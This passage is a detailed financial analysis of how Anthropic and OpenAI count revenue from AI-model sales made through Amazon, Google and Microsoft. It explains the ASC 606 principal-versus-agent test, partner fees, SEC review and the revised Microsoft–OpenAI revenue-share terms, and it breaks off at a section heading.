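Recorded revenue is always out of date by the time investors see it. When Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, its accounts stopped at June 30. They showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Doubling that gives $32.6 billion a year, but by the time the prospectus became public, customers were spending at a rate of about $81 billion a year. The third-quarter results came a week later and narrowed the difference, but they were also out of date because they reflect average sales around the middle of August.

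Past quarters don't settle how fast revenue will grow next, either. Cape Fear Advisors used the filing to project Anthropic's revenue for next year. It got about $82 billion by assuming the third quarter's slowdown would continue, and $193 billion by using the slowest of eight growth rates it measured from the filing. Anthropic disclosed its October run rate after Cape Fear published these projections on October 29. That run rate narrows the range because it makes the lower projection look too pessimistic. If sales stayed at October's level, Anthropic would bring in $81 billion next year, so $82 billion implies almost no further growth.

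Neither figure is a good guide to how secure the revenue is. The contracted revenue that Anthropic has yet to record, listed separately in its accounts, helps show this. Sacra puts it at $13.8 billion at the end of September, about two months of sales at October's pace. Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those sales, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, were properly recorded under the accounting rules, but Anthropic could lose such revenue by enforcing its terms.

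## The accounting rule that decides who counts the whole sale

Whether a cloud partner's cut belongs in an AI company's revenue depends on ASC 606, the part of GAAP that covers revenue from contracts with customers. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, requires each company involved in a sale to determine whether it is the principal, which provides the product itself, or an agent, which arranges for the other company to provide it. A principal reports the full price the customer pays. An agent reports only its fee or commission, which may be the money it keeps after paying the other company (FASB, 2016).

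### One $100 sale, counted both ways

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an AI model through a cloud partner. The partner keeps $20, and the AI company spends $50 on computing to serve the customer.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $20 | – |
| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| Operating profit | $30 | $30 |
| Operating profit ÷ revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

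The AI company earns a $30 profit and receives the same cash under both methods, but the profit is a different percentage of revenue. If computing cost $90, the company would lose $10 under both methods, which is 10% of gross revenue or 12.5% of net revenue. Gross reporting therefore makes both profits and losses look smaller relative to revenue.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product but before costs such as sales and marketing, can change in the opposite direction. In June, Futurum Group wrote that Anthropic lists its partners' cut under sales and marketing. Treated that way, the sale in the table has a gross margin of 50% under gross reporting and 37.5% under net reporting. If the company counted the cut as a direct cost instead, the gross margin under gross reporting would be 30%. An investor comparing two AI companies' gross margins needs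 to know where each company records its partners' cut.

Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate if the partners' percentage and the share of sales going through partners stay constant. If partwners keep 20% and a company goes from selling $100 directly and $100 through partners in one year to $100 directly and $300 through partners in the next, its gross revenue doubles from $200 to $400, while its net revenue grows 89%, from $180 to $340. If direct sales had grown by $200 instead, net revenue would have grown faster than gross. A smaller partner cut raises only net revenue. If the cut on the original $100 partner sale fell from $20 to $10, net revenue from that sale would rise 12.5%, from $80 to $90.

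The larger the partner's cut, the more gross revenue exceeds net revenue. If the partner keeps a fraction c of the price, gross revenue is 1 ÷ (1 − c) times net revenue. A 20% cut makes gross revenue 1.25 times net. On OpenAI's sales through Azure, where Microsoft keeps 80%, gross revenue would be five times net. An investor who values a company at ten times its revenue would then value the same $100 of customer spending at $1,000 using gross revenue or $200 using net.

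### The control test

Deloitte's *General Considerations* describes two steps for applying the rule. A company first identifies the product or service the customer will receive, then assesses whether it controls that product or service before the customer gets it. If it does, it is the principal. Control means being able to direct how the product or service is used and obtain nearly all of its remaining benefits. It includes being able to prevent others from doing so.

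A shop that buys shoes to resell controls them before it sells them, because it can sell them to anyone, move them to another branch or keep them. A travel website never controls the airline seat it sells, so it counts only its booking fee as revenue. *ASC 606 Principal vs. Agent*, a guide from the billing software company BillingPlatform, treats flight and hotel bookings as classic examples of a company acting as an agent.

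A company must assess each distinct product or service in a contract separately, and it can be the principal for one and an agent for another. On the same monthly bill, Amazon could be the principal for data storage and an agent for Claude.

ASC 606 lists three indicators that a company has control:

- It has the main responsibility for providing the product or service. RevenueHub, an online accounting guide, gives the example of being responsible for whether the product meets the customer's expectations.
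- It bears inventory risk, meaning it could lose money on goods or capacity it has committed to before finding a customer.
- It can set the price.

The indicators support the control test but don't replace it. FASB wrote that companies should not use them as a checklist, and Jonathan Wiggins, an accountant at the SEC, repeated the warning at a conference in 2021, according to Deloitte's guide. A company that meets two of the three may still not be the principal. Even being responsible to the customer under a contract doesn't prove that a company controls a service someone else performs, as BillingPlatform points out.

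### How the test applies to a model on a partner's servers

It is easy to see who controls a pair of shoes before a sale, but harder with an AI model's answers, because the model produces each one only when a customer's request arrives. For a service like this, control depends mainly on whether one company has the right to make the other perform the service on its behalf.

If the contract lets an AI company direct a cloud company to run the model for the AI company's customers, the cloud company is in effect a subcontractor and the AI company is the principal. If the cloud company has instead acquired the right to offer the model as part of its own service, the AI company is a supplier and the cloud company is the principal. The servers, the model and the customer's screen could look the same in both cases.

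The indicators are less helpful for AI models sold through a cloud company than for goods such as shoes. Responsibility is often divided, because only the AI company can fix a model that gives poor answers and only the cloud company can repair its servers. The terms the customer accepts may show which company has promised a working service overall.

An AI company has no stock of unsold answers, so its closest equivalent to inventory risk is paying for computing capacity before it knows whether customers will use it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its leased planes even if the seats are empty. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. These commitments support treating Anthropic as the principal in a cloud sale only if the customer's requests run on capacity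 it has committed to pay for. If the requests run on servers that the partner would otherwise rent to someone else, the partner bears the risk. The cost of training the model doesn't show which company is the principal, since a supplier also has to pay to develop what it supplies.

Price is the clearest of the three if the AI company sets it and the partner receives a fixed percentage. It is less clear if the partner can offer its own discounts or includes the model in a deal covering the customer's whole cloud bill.

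### The case for each reading

The argument for gross reporting is that the customer is buying a particular model and the cloud company is only one place to buy it. A business that wants Claude can get it directly from Anthropic or through any of three cloud partners. On this view, the cloud company is like the travel website and the AI company is like the airline. Futurum Group describes Anthropic's position similarly, with the cloud companies as distribution channels. The argument is stronger if the AI company also decides which versions to offer and what customers may use them for, because it is then directing the service's use.

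The argument for net reporting is that the cloud company signs the contract, sends the bill, runs the servers and may handle the customer's complaints. On this reading, it is like a furniture manufacturer that buys goods from several vendors to make its products, an example RevenueHub uses. The AI developer is like one of those vendors, which wouldn't count the price of the finished furniture as its own revenue. OpenAI's position is similar, since according to Futurum Group it treats Microsoft as the primary provider of models sold on Azure.

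Strictly speaking, the timber merchant is a supplier, not an agent. It sells to the manufacturer and reports the full price the manufacturer pays. An AI company that licenses its model to a cloud company could likewise be a supplier whose customer is the cloud company. Its revenue would be the same as under net reporting, because it would count only what the cloud company pays it.

Neither comparison fits perfectly. A cloud company may run the model itself, while a travel website doesn't fly the plane. A furniture manufacturer turns timber into a different product, but a cloud customer often chooses the model by name and gets much the same answers as it would from the AI company. Futurum Group considers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions defensible, even though they produce very different revenue figures for economically similar sales.

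Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, reached a similar view when Axios asked her about OpenAI and Anthropic. She said that two companies "with the same business model" can "come to a different conclusion", depending on their contracts with customers and the arguments they make to the SEC. She said the test depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

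Her second criterion matches the first of the three indicators. Her first criterion is looser than the ASC 606 test, which is based on control of the service. A travel website may know its customers far better than the airline does and still be an agent. In cloud sales, the cloud company usually has the closer relationship with the customer, so Anthropic's gross reporting would be hard to defend if that relationship decided who counts the whole sale.

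### Why companies cannot simply choose

ASC 606 doesn't let a company choose between reporting gross and net revenue. A company that controls the service must report gross, even if it thinks net would be more informative, and one that doesn't control the service may not report gross to look bigger. Axios also reported two remarks that could suggest companies have a choice: OpenAI sees net revenue as more accurate, and Lucas Ward, head of the financial verification company Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science".

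Contracts can divide control in unclear ways, so two careful accountants may weigh the same terms differently. If the contract is clear, a company that wants a different answer has to change the contract, for instance by letting its partner set prices and take over responsibility for the service. That would also change who bears the losses if something goes wrong, which is a major change to make for a different revenue figure.

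Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's prospectus contains its first audited annual accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read* that the company books sales through cloud marketplaces gross. An outside auditor has therefore accepted gross reporting for 2025 at least. The auditor saw the contracts, so its acceptance is better evidence than any outsider's comparison with airlines or timber. That acceptance doesn't show that OpenAI is wrong, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may divide control differently.

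### What the SEC checks, and when its letters come out

SEC staff can challenge a company's accounting before the company sells shares to the public. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that the staff may read a whole filing, only the financial statements, or only the parts on particular issues. They concentrate on important disclosures that appear to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards. They send comments to the company, which replies by letter and changes the filing if necessary. The Office of the Chief Accountant handles questions about how to apply GAAP.

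Futurum Group predicted in June that SEC staff would look closely at whether Anthropic was the principal in its cloud sales. Deloitte's *The New Revenue Standard* lists this subject among the staff's common concerns under the standard that preceded ASC 606, and describes similar issues the staff raised after the change. But the SEC completes many reviews without sending any comments, and no public document yet shows that its staff asked Anthropic about this.

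The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on November 18, according to the company's announcement that its share sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). A company can request this once it has resolved all the SEC staff's comments, so the staff probably had no remaining objection to gross reporting. That is weaker than approval, because the SEC has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy, according to a notice at the front of the document, and it holds the company responsible for both.

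The letters should reveal more. The SEC publishes its comments and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after a registration becomes effective. Allowing for Thanksgiving, Anthropic's letters can't come out before about December 17, 2026. They may include comments on its confidential June draft. PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process* notes that the SEC eventually releases letters about confidential filings even for emerging growth companies, a class of smaller issuers with lighter disclosure duties. The SEC won't release letters about OpenAI's draft until after OpenAI's own registration is effective.

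If the staff raised the question, the most useful part of the letters would be Anthropic's description of its contracts, including who sets the price and who must provide the service. The letters may also show whether the staff asked for figures on each partner. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, complained on November 3 that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each. They urged the SEC to ask for more information.

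### Publishing revenue on a rival's basis

Since the two companies report differently, either might want to publish a second figure calculated the other's way. That figure would normally be a non-GAAP measure, meaning one that departs from the accounting rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, two sets of SEC requirements cover such measures. Regulation G applies to public statements by companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, and requires them to give the closest GAAP figure as well. Item 10(e) applies to documents filed with the SEC, including a prospectus on Form S-1.

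Question 100.04 of the SEC staff's guidance on these requirements addresses this kind of conversion. The staff updated it on December 13, 2022, and the Center for Audit Quality reproduced the text in an alert (CAQ, 2023). It gives examples of measures the staff may consider misleading, including a revenue figure that deducts transaction costs as if the company were an agent when GAAP requires gross reporting. The guidance also covers the reverse, a gross figure where GAAP requires a net one. KPMG's handbook *Non-GAAP financial measures* still gives December 2022 as the date of the latest update.

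Anthropic would match the first example if it published revenue after deducting its partners' cut, and OpenAI would match the reverse case if it added Microsoft's share to its own revenue. According to Deloitte's *What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?*, some companies have offered to explain their calculations in detail so that they could keep using a measure the staff considered misleading, but the guidance indicates that even detailed disclosure may not cure the problem. The guidance is not an absolute ban, though, because the SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2022) says that whether an adjustment misleads depends on the company's facts and circumstances.

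OpenAI has already shown investors a figure on Anthropic's basis. Mills reported that the $70 billion run rate published in September came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Regulation G probably didn't cover that figure, since OpenAI is still a private company and gave it to investors privately. Item 10(e) will apply when OpenAI publishes its prospectus, so presenting such a figure there as revenue would risk an objection from SEC staff.

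A run rate may not count as a non-GAAP measure. Companies often treat it as an operating metric, like the number of subscribers, and the SEC has separate guidance for those. Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics* describes a January 2020 SEC release on how existing disclosure rules apply to metrics in management's discussion of results. Under that release, a company should define its metric, explain how it calculates it and disclose any important change in method. A listed company that changed its multiplier from 12 to 13 would therefore need to tell investors if the effect was material. However, if a company presented a converted run rate as revenue that GAAP doesn't allow it to count, calling it an operating metric would not remove the SEC staff's concern.

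Publishing the missing amounts would be safer than publishing a second revenue figure. Anthropic could state how much it pays its partners, so that readers could subtract the payments themselves. OpenAI could publish what customers spend on its models through Azure, if Microsoft shared the data and allowed publication. Online marketplaces similarly report the total value of goods sold on their sites separately from their own revenue. Analysts and journalists are freer to publish converted figures because Regulation G covers only companies' own statements, but they still need these amounts to do the conversion.

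## How Anthropic counts sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross because it considers itself the principal and treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as distribution channels for Claude. Whether gross reporting is correct depends on its contracts with them. Its prospectus describes what it pays these partners and some of the contract terms.

### One purchase of Claude through Amazon

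Suppose an insurer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon adds the $100 to the insurer's cloud bill and collects the money. But the insurer's contract for Claude is with Anthropic, which sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. These terms come from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in late September. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026) describes them in detail in Chinese.

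Claude runs on Amazon's servers, but Anthropic bears at least part of the cost. Its computing expenses include the cost of "serving customer workloads through partner channels", according to a passage of the prospectus quoted by Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*. Amazon also keeps a fee for the sale, which averaged about $16 per $100 in 2025. The purchase therefore appears in three places in Anthropic's accounts:

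| Amount | Where Anthropic records it |
|---|---|
| The $100 the insurer pays | Revenue |
| The $16 Amazon keeps | Expense, under "sales, marketing and partnerships" |
| Anthropic's cost of running Claude for the insurer | Expense, under "compute and infrastructure" |

Anthropic has $84 left to pay for computing and everything else.

Anthropic also has to wait for the money from sales through cloud partners. At the end of 2025, customers owed it $909 million in total, and outside companies were collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. That is more than the cloud partners' share of sales, probably because their customers pay later. If the partners made about 48% of fourth-quarter sales, the money they were collecting equaled roughly seven weeks of their sales, compared with about a month for the rest of the business. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that a dispute or delay in collecting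 these payments could hurt its cash flow.

These terms strengthen the case for gross reporting. Anthropic signs the contract with the customer, so one argument for net reporting, that the cloud company signs it, doesn't apply. Anthropic also sets the price and is responsible for the service, which are both signs of control under the accounting rule, and paying to run the model is consistent with control. The case would be weaker if, for example, Amazon can give its own discounts on Claude, because Anthropic would then have less control over the price than its description suggests.

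Anthropic's disclosures about its largest customers are consistent with its method. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. If Anthropic had treated Amazon and Google as the buyers of everything sold through their platforms, at least one of them would have accounted for more than 23%. So Anthropic must count the end buyer, such as the insurer, as its customer, as a principal would.

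According to a June report, OpenAI objected to this method, telling investors and employees that gross reporting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice and reports gross because it is the principal. The accounting rule can lead the two companies to different methods, so their statements don't contradict each other. Damodaran, the finance professor, considers either method acceptable in principle if a company uses it consistently, according to 董. He thinks the priority is to give investors as much clarity as possible.

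### What the 47% and the 16 cents measure

According to the Reuters report, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, and 16 cents of each dollar went to them. These figures spread widely at the end of September. Both are for 2025, but they are percentages of different amounts.

Customers bought about $2.16 billion of Claude through the two companies' cloud marketplaces, or 47% of Anthropic's total revenue of $4.585 billion. The partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those marketplace sales, which Reuters calculated from about $351 million in distribution fees, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The fees were a little under 8 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's total revenue.

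If Amazon and Google stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would probably lose less than 47% of its sales, because some customers would buy directly from Anthropic or through Microsoft. But a company that keeps its data and budget with Amazon might find a rival model on Bedrock more convenient.

The share of sales made through cloud partners rose quickly until 2025, then leveled off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts it at 48% for the first half of 2026. The table combines these shares with revenue figures from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and partner fees calculated from the Reuters report and the passages Haranas quotes.

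| Period | Total revenue | Share through cloud partners | Sales through cloud partners | Partner fees | Fees per $100 of those sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | about $10 million | about $8 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $351 million | $16 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $2.7–2.8 billion | about $35 |

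Subtracting the 2025 increase of $341 million from the 2025 total of $351 million gives fees of about $10 million for 2024. Rounding could noticeably change a figure this small, but the fees rose so much afterward that this hardly matters.

### Partner fees in 2026

The 16-cent figure was badly out of date by the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in those six months, up from $120 million a year earlier. It attributed $2.7 billion of the increase to higher fees for channel partners and $273 million to marketing and advertising.

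Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the headline on Haranas's article gives that increase as the total. The total must have been slightly higher, because Anthropic also paid some fees in the first half of 2025, at most the $120 million it spent on the whole category. Total fees for the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. That is about 35% of the $7.8 billion sold through cloud partners, more than double the 2025 rate.

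One possible reason is that the contracts or the mix of partners changed. Semafor reports that the percentages differ between partnerships. Microsoft signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic in November 2025, so the agreement had little effect on that year's average. But Microsoft alone is unlikely to have doubled the average unless it made a large share of the sales or took an exceptionally large cut.

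Alternatively, the fee may depend on how profitable the sales are. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships may change as a percentage of revenue with the terms of its distribution agreements and with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". That cost would affect partners' fees if they took a share of what remained after it, but not if they took a fixed percentage of the price.

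For example, suppose a partner receives half of what is left after computing costs. If running Claude costs $68 on a $100 sale, the partner gets half of the remaining $32, or $16. If the cost falls to $30, the partner gets $35 under the same contract and price. Rijo reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Those percentages include the cost of training new models, so they don't show what it costs to serve a cloud customer. Still, a profit-sharing arrangement would explain both the wording in the prospectus and the steady rise in the table better than a fixed percentage would.

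Because Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, the rise in partners' fees doesn't reduce its reported revenue. A $100 cloud sale added $100 to revenue in both periods, but Anthropic kept about $84 of it in 2025 and about $65 in the first half of 2026. Across all sales, direct and through partners, fees rose from just under 8% of revenue to about 17%. The 17% isn't comparable with the 16% reported in September, which has a different base.

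Anthropic's November 2 amendment replaced the half-year accounts with nine-month ones. The second-quarter revenue that Rijo reports from it is unchanged. If partner fees stayed at 17% of revenue, they came to roughly $5.6 billion of the $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue. The fees may have been lower if partners share the profit, because Anthropic paid for a lot of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. Nolan reports that its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of that spending.

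### Which companies count as channel partners

In the technology business, a channel partner can be any company that helps sell another company's product. Haranas, whose magazine, CRN, covers resellers and consultancies, took the $2.7 billion to refer to such companies. His example is Caylent, which helps businesses use Claude and has gone from about 100 Anthropic certifications to more than 1,300 this year. He also wrote that the $3.17 billion excludes Anthropic's spending on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google.

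He is right about Anthropic's payments to those companies for computing, which are in a separate category, but the $3.17 billion includes their fees for selling Claude. The Reuters report lists those fees under sales, marketing and partnerships, and The Decoder described the same treatment in March, before the prospectus became public.

Consultancies may receive some of the channel partner fees too, but probably only a small part. Anthropic committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to a program that pays for partners' training, certification and joint marketing. Even if the whole $100 million counted as fees in the first half, the cloud companies would have received at least $2.6 billion, or about 33% of the sales they made. Commissions to consultancies could lower that share, but they would have to exceed $1.4 billion to bring it back to 16%.

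The $351 million figure for 2025 doesn't show how the fees divide, because Reuters calculated the figure itself and may have assumed that every channel partner was a cloud company.

### Computing is a separate expense

Anthropic pays the same three cloud companies far more for computing than for selling Claude. Its compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times its partner fees. Most of this went to cloud providers for computing to train Anthropic's models and run them for customers, including those who buy directly from Anthropic.

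Converting Anthropic's revenue to a net basis means subtracting only the partner fees. The computing Anthropic buys from the cloud companies isn't subtracted, because it is an ordinary cost of providing the service, and OpenAI doesn't subtract its computing costs from revenue either. Subtracting everything Anthropic pays the cloud companies could wrongly remove nearly $12 billion from first-half revenue of $16.3 billion.

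If sales through a partner fall, so do the fees Anthropic owes that partner, because it owes a fee only when a customer buys Claude there. But Anthropic must pay for most of the computing it has committed to buy, even if it doesn't use it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. The Amazon commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and averages $11 billion a year.

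Anthropic presents its ties to the cloud companies as a strength because their sales forces reach customers on a scale that it thinks no single company could easily match. It also acknowledges the risks of depending on a few partners that sell competing AI models and can see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warns that this knowledge could influence how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

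Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, based on an April filing and Anthropic's February valuation. Google received an option to buy up to $10 billion of nonvoting shares at the public offering price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these shares as mainly strategic business partners. Money they invest is not revenue for Anthropic, even if Anthropic later spends it on their computing. The cloud companies are also customers, and what they pay for their own use of Claude counts as revenue.

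### Can two companies count the same $100?

Each company applies the control test to its own role in the sale, so Anthropic's decision to count the full $100 doesn't determine what Amazon counts. If Amazon is an agent, its revenue from selling the insurer $100 of Claude is its fee, about $35 at the average rate for the first half of 2026. If Amazon concluded that it was the principal, both companies would count the full $100 as revenue, and Amazon would count the $65 it passes to Anthropic as an expense.

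Anthropic and a cloud partner could hardly both be right to count the full sale, because normally only one company controls a service before the customer receives it. If Anthropic's description of its contracts is accurate, Amazon should count only its fee, as should Google and Microsoft if their contracts are similar. But no accounting step automatically corrects the overlap if the companies disagree. Sales between two companies are removed from their combined accounts when one controls the other. Amazon is only an investor in Anthropic, so their revenues stay separate.

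Microsoft could count sales of OpenAI's models and Claude differently on the same customer's bill. If it agrees with OpenAI that Microsoft is the principal for OpenAI's models on Azure, it counts the full $100 when a customer buys $100 of an OpenAI model, but only its fee when the customer buys $100 of Claude. Microsoft's cloud revenue would then grow more slowly if customers switched from OpenAI's models to Claude, even if they spent the same amount.

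Amazon's gains on its investment in Anthropic are easy to confuse with income from selling Claude. Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than from advertising. That income came from the rising value of its notes and shares, and doesn't show how much Claude Amazon sold or whether Amazon counted those sales gross. EconoTimes' account of Amazon's second-quarter report is also about the investment, which came to $18 billion by the end of June. Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't break down fees by partner. That breakdown would make it easier to compare Anthropic's side of these sales with its partners' side.

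Some of the money appears in both companies' revenue even when Amazon counts only its fee. Suppose Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for the computing needed to serve the insurer. Amazon's revenue is then $75, the $35 fee plus the $40 for computing. Adding Anthropic's $100, the two companies report $175 of revenue from a customer who spent $100. If Amazon counted the full $100 sale instead of only its fee, the total would be $240.

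The $175 involves no accounting error, since a steelmaker and a carmaker also both count the value of the steel in a car. But adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' AI revenue overstates how much customers spend on AI.

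## How OpenAI counts its own sales and those made by Microsoft

OpenAI counts its own sales in full and treats the 20% it owes Microsoft on them as a cost. As of March 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI counted only what Microsoft paid it, which was also 20%. People often confuse the payment OpenAI makes with the one it received because the percentage was the same. In April the companies ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, so the March description of Azure sales is out of date.

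OpenAI reports revenue from its own sales, such as ChatGPT subscriptions, before deducting Microsoft's 20%, according to The Decoder. Its $25 billion of annualized revenue in February therefore includes that 20%. OpenAI reports only Azure sales net. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, gives the common summary that Anthropic reports revenue gross and OpenAI reports it net, but this is wrong about OpenAI's own sales, which bring in most of its revenue.

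### A $100 sale, direct and through Azure

Under the terms that applied in March, the same $100 of customer spending had very different effects on OpenAI's accounts:

| | Customer buys from OpenAI | Customer buys from Microsoft on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $100 | $20 |
| OpenAI's payment to Microsoft | $20 | – |
| Left for OpenAI before computing costs | $80 | $20 |

The difference in profit was smaller than the difference in revenue. OpenAI pays for the computing behind its own sales, while Microsoft presumably pays to run the models it sells on Azure. If computing costs $50, OpenAI makes a profit of $30 on the direct sale and $20 on the Azure sale. The direct sale brings OpenAI five times as much revenue as the Azure sale, but only one and a half times as much profit.

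The control test applies to each sale separately. OpenAI can report its own sales gross because no other seller is involved, even though it regards Microsoft as the principal in Azure sales.

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its direct sales under their partnership agreement, even on ChatGPT subscriptions, which Microsoft has no part in selling. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Amazon a fee for selling Claude to customers.

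OpenAI's revenue could therefore grow without customers spending more. If a business moved $100 of spending from Azure to OpenAI's own API, OpenAI's revenue from that spending rose from $20 to $100. Moving the same spending from Amazon to Anthropic at the same price leaves Anthropic's revenue unchanged.

### How the agreement changed

The partnership began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept special terms for the API. Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company allowed to sell OpenAI's models.

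The companies have described the revenue share in three joint statements since October 2025, but none gives the percentage. The 20% figure comes from press reports, such as heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, and from leaked documents.

Microsoft (2025) published the first statement on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The revenue share was to last until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI would also make its payments over a longer period, so the cash it paid in any one year could be less than the share it owed on that year's sales.

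Microsoft (2026) published the second on February 27, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The companies said that the revenue share was unchanged and had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The Information's March report came a few days later, so it described these terms.

Under the third statement, which Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but the total is now capped. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so a finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI would not end them early.

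OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) describes the lost income as the price of that flexibility. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

### What the April change does to OpenAI's revenue

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) confirms that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share on the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud. An Azure sale that added $20 to OpenAI's revenue in March should therefore now add nothing. In June, Futurum Group still gave the example of OpenAI counting about 20 cents of each dollar sold through a cloud partner, but for Azure that example reflects the old terms.

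OpenAI's published accounts may be less simple. The April statement doesn't give a date for Microsoft's last payment, and some money for earlier sales may have arrived later. OpenAI also still licenses its models to Microsoft. OpenAI's accountants could treat the cap on the company's own payments as partial compensation for that license and record some of the benefit as revenue. No source suggests they have done so.

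The change also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI should report Azure sales gross. On a $100 sale, it would have to record $100 of revenue and a $100 expense, because Microsoft now keeps the full amount. A company can be the principal in a sale on which it makes no profit, but a principal normally has some claim to the customer's money, and OpenAI no longer has any claim to the money from Azure sales.

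The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft affects its costs, not its revenue. A direct sale of $100 adds $100 to revenue whether or not OpenAI has reached the cap. OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 of that sale until it reaches the cap, and nothing afterward. The April agreement therefore lowered OpenAI's reported revenue immediately in exchange for possible savings later.

The change also gives Microsoft more reason to promote OpenAI's models to its customers, because Microsoft now keeps all of a $100 Azure sale instead of $80. OpenAI has more reason to win those customers over to its own API, because $100 of spending that moves there from Azure now adds $100 to its revenue instead of $80.

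### Sales through Amazon

OpenAI's models became available on Amazon's cloud the day after the April agreement. OpenAI (2026) also announced two other products there, its programming tool Codex and a service for building software agents on Bedrock. All three began as limited previews, so they probably added little to OpenAI's revenue that spring. Axios reported that Google was also studying how it might work with OpenAI.

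OpenAI has not said publicly whether it counts these sales gross or net. The closest evidence is from October, when Mills reported that OpenAI records only its share of "certain partner sales". The word "certain" suggests that OpenAI may count other partner sales in full, but Mills doesn't name the partners in either group. OpenAI's treatment of Azure sales doesn't show how it counts these, because its contract with Amazon may give it more control over the service.

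OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Amazon "a critical distribution channel" in a memo to staff, quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leans on AWS Bedrock for the future of business AI adoption*. She was writing about sales strategy, though Anthropic uses similar language to explain why it reports cloud sales gross. In the same memo, she criticized Anthropic for "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Google and Amazon, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI would be doing the same thing if it counted its Amazon sales in full.

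Microsoft may also receive part of the money from an Amazon sale, since the February statement said the revenue share covers partnerships with other clouds. Suppose a customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Amazon keeps $20. (The real percentage isn't public.) Microsoft's 20% could apply either to the customer's $100 or to the $80 that reaches OpenAI:

| | Share applies to $100 | Share applies to $80 |
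|---|---|---|
| Amazon keeps | $20 | $20 |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | $20 | $16 |
| Left for OpenAI before any computing costs | $60 | $64 |

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft determines which column is right. Whether OpenAI's revenue is $100 or $80 depends separately on who controls the service. In either case, OpenAI keeps less than the $80 it would keep from a direct sale, but far more than it now gets from an Azure sale.

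### What the leaked payments show

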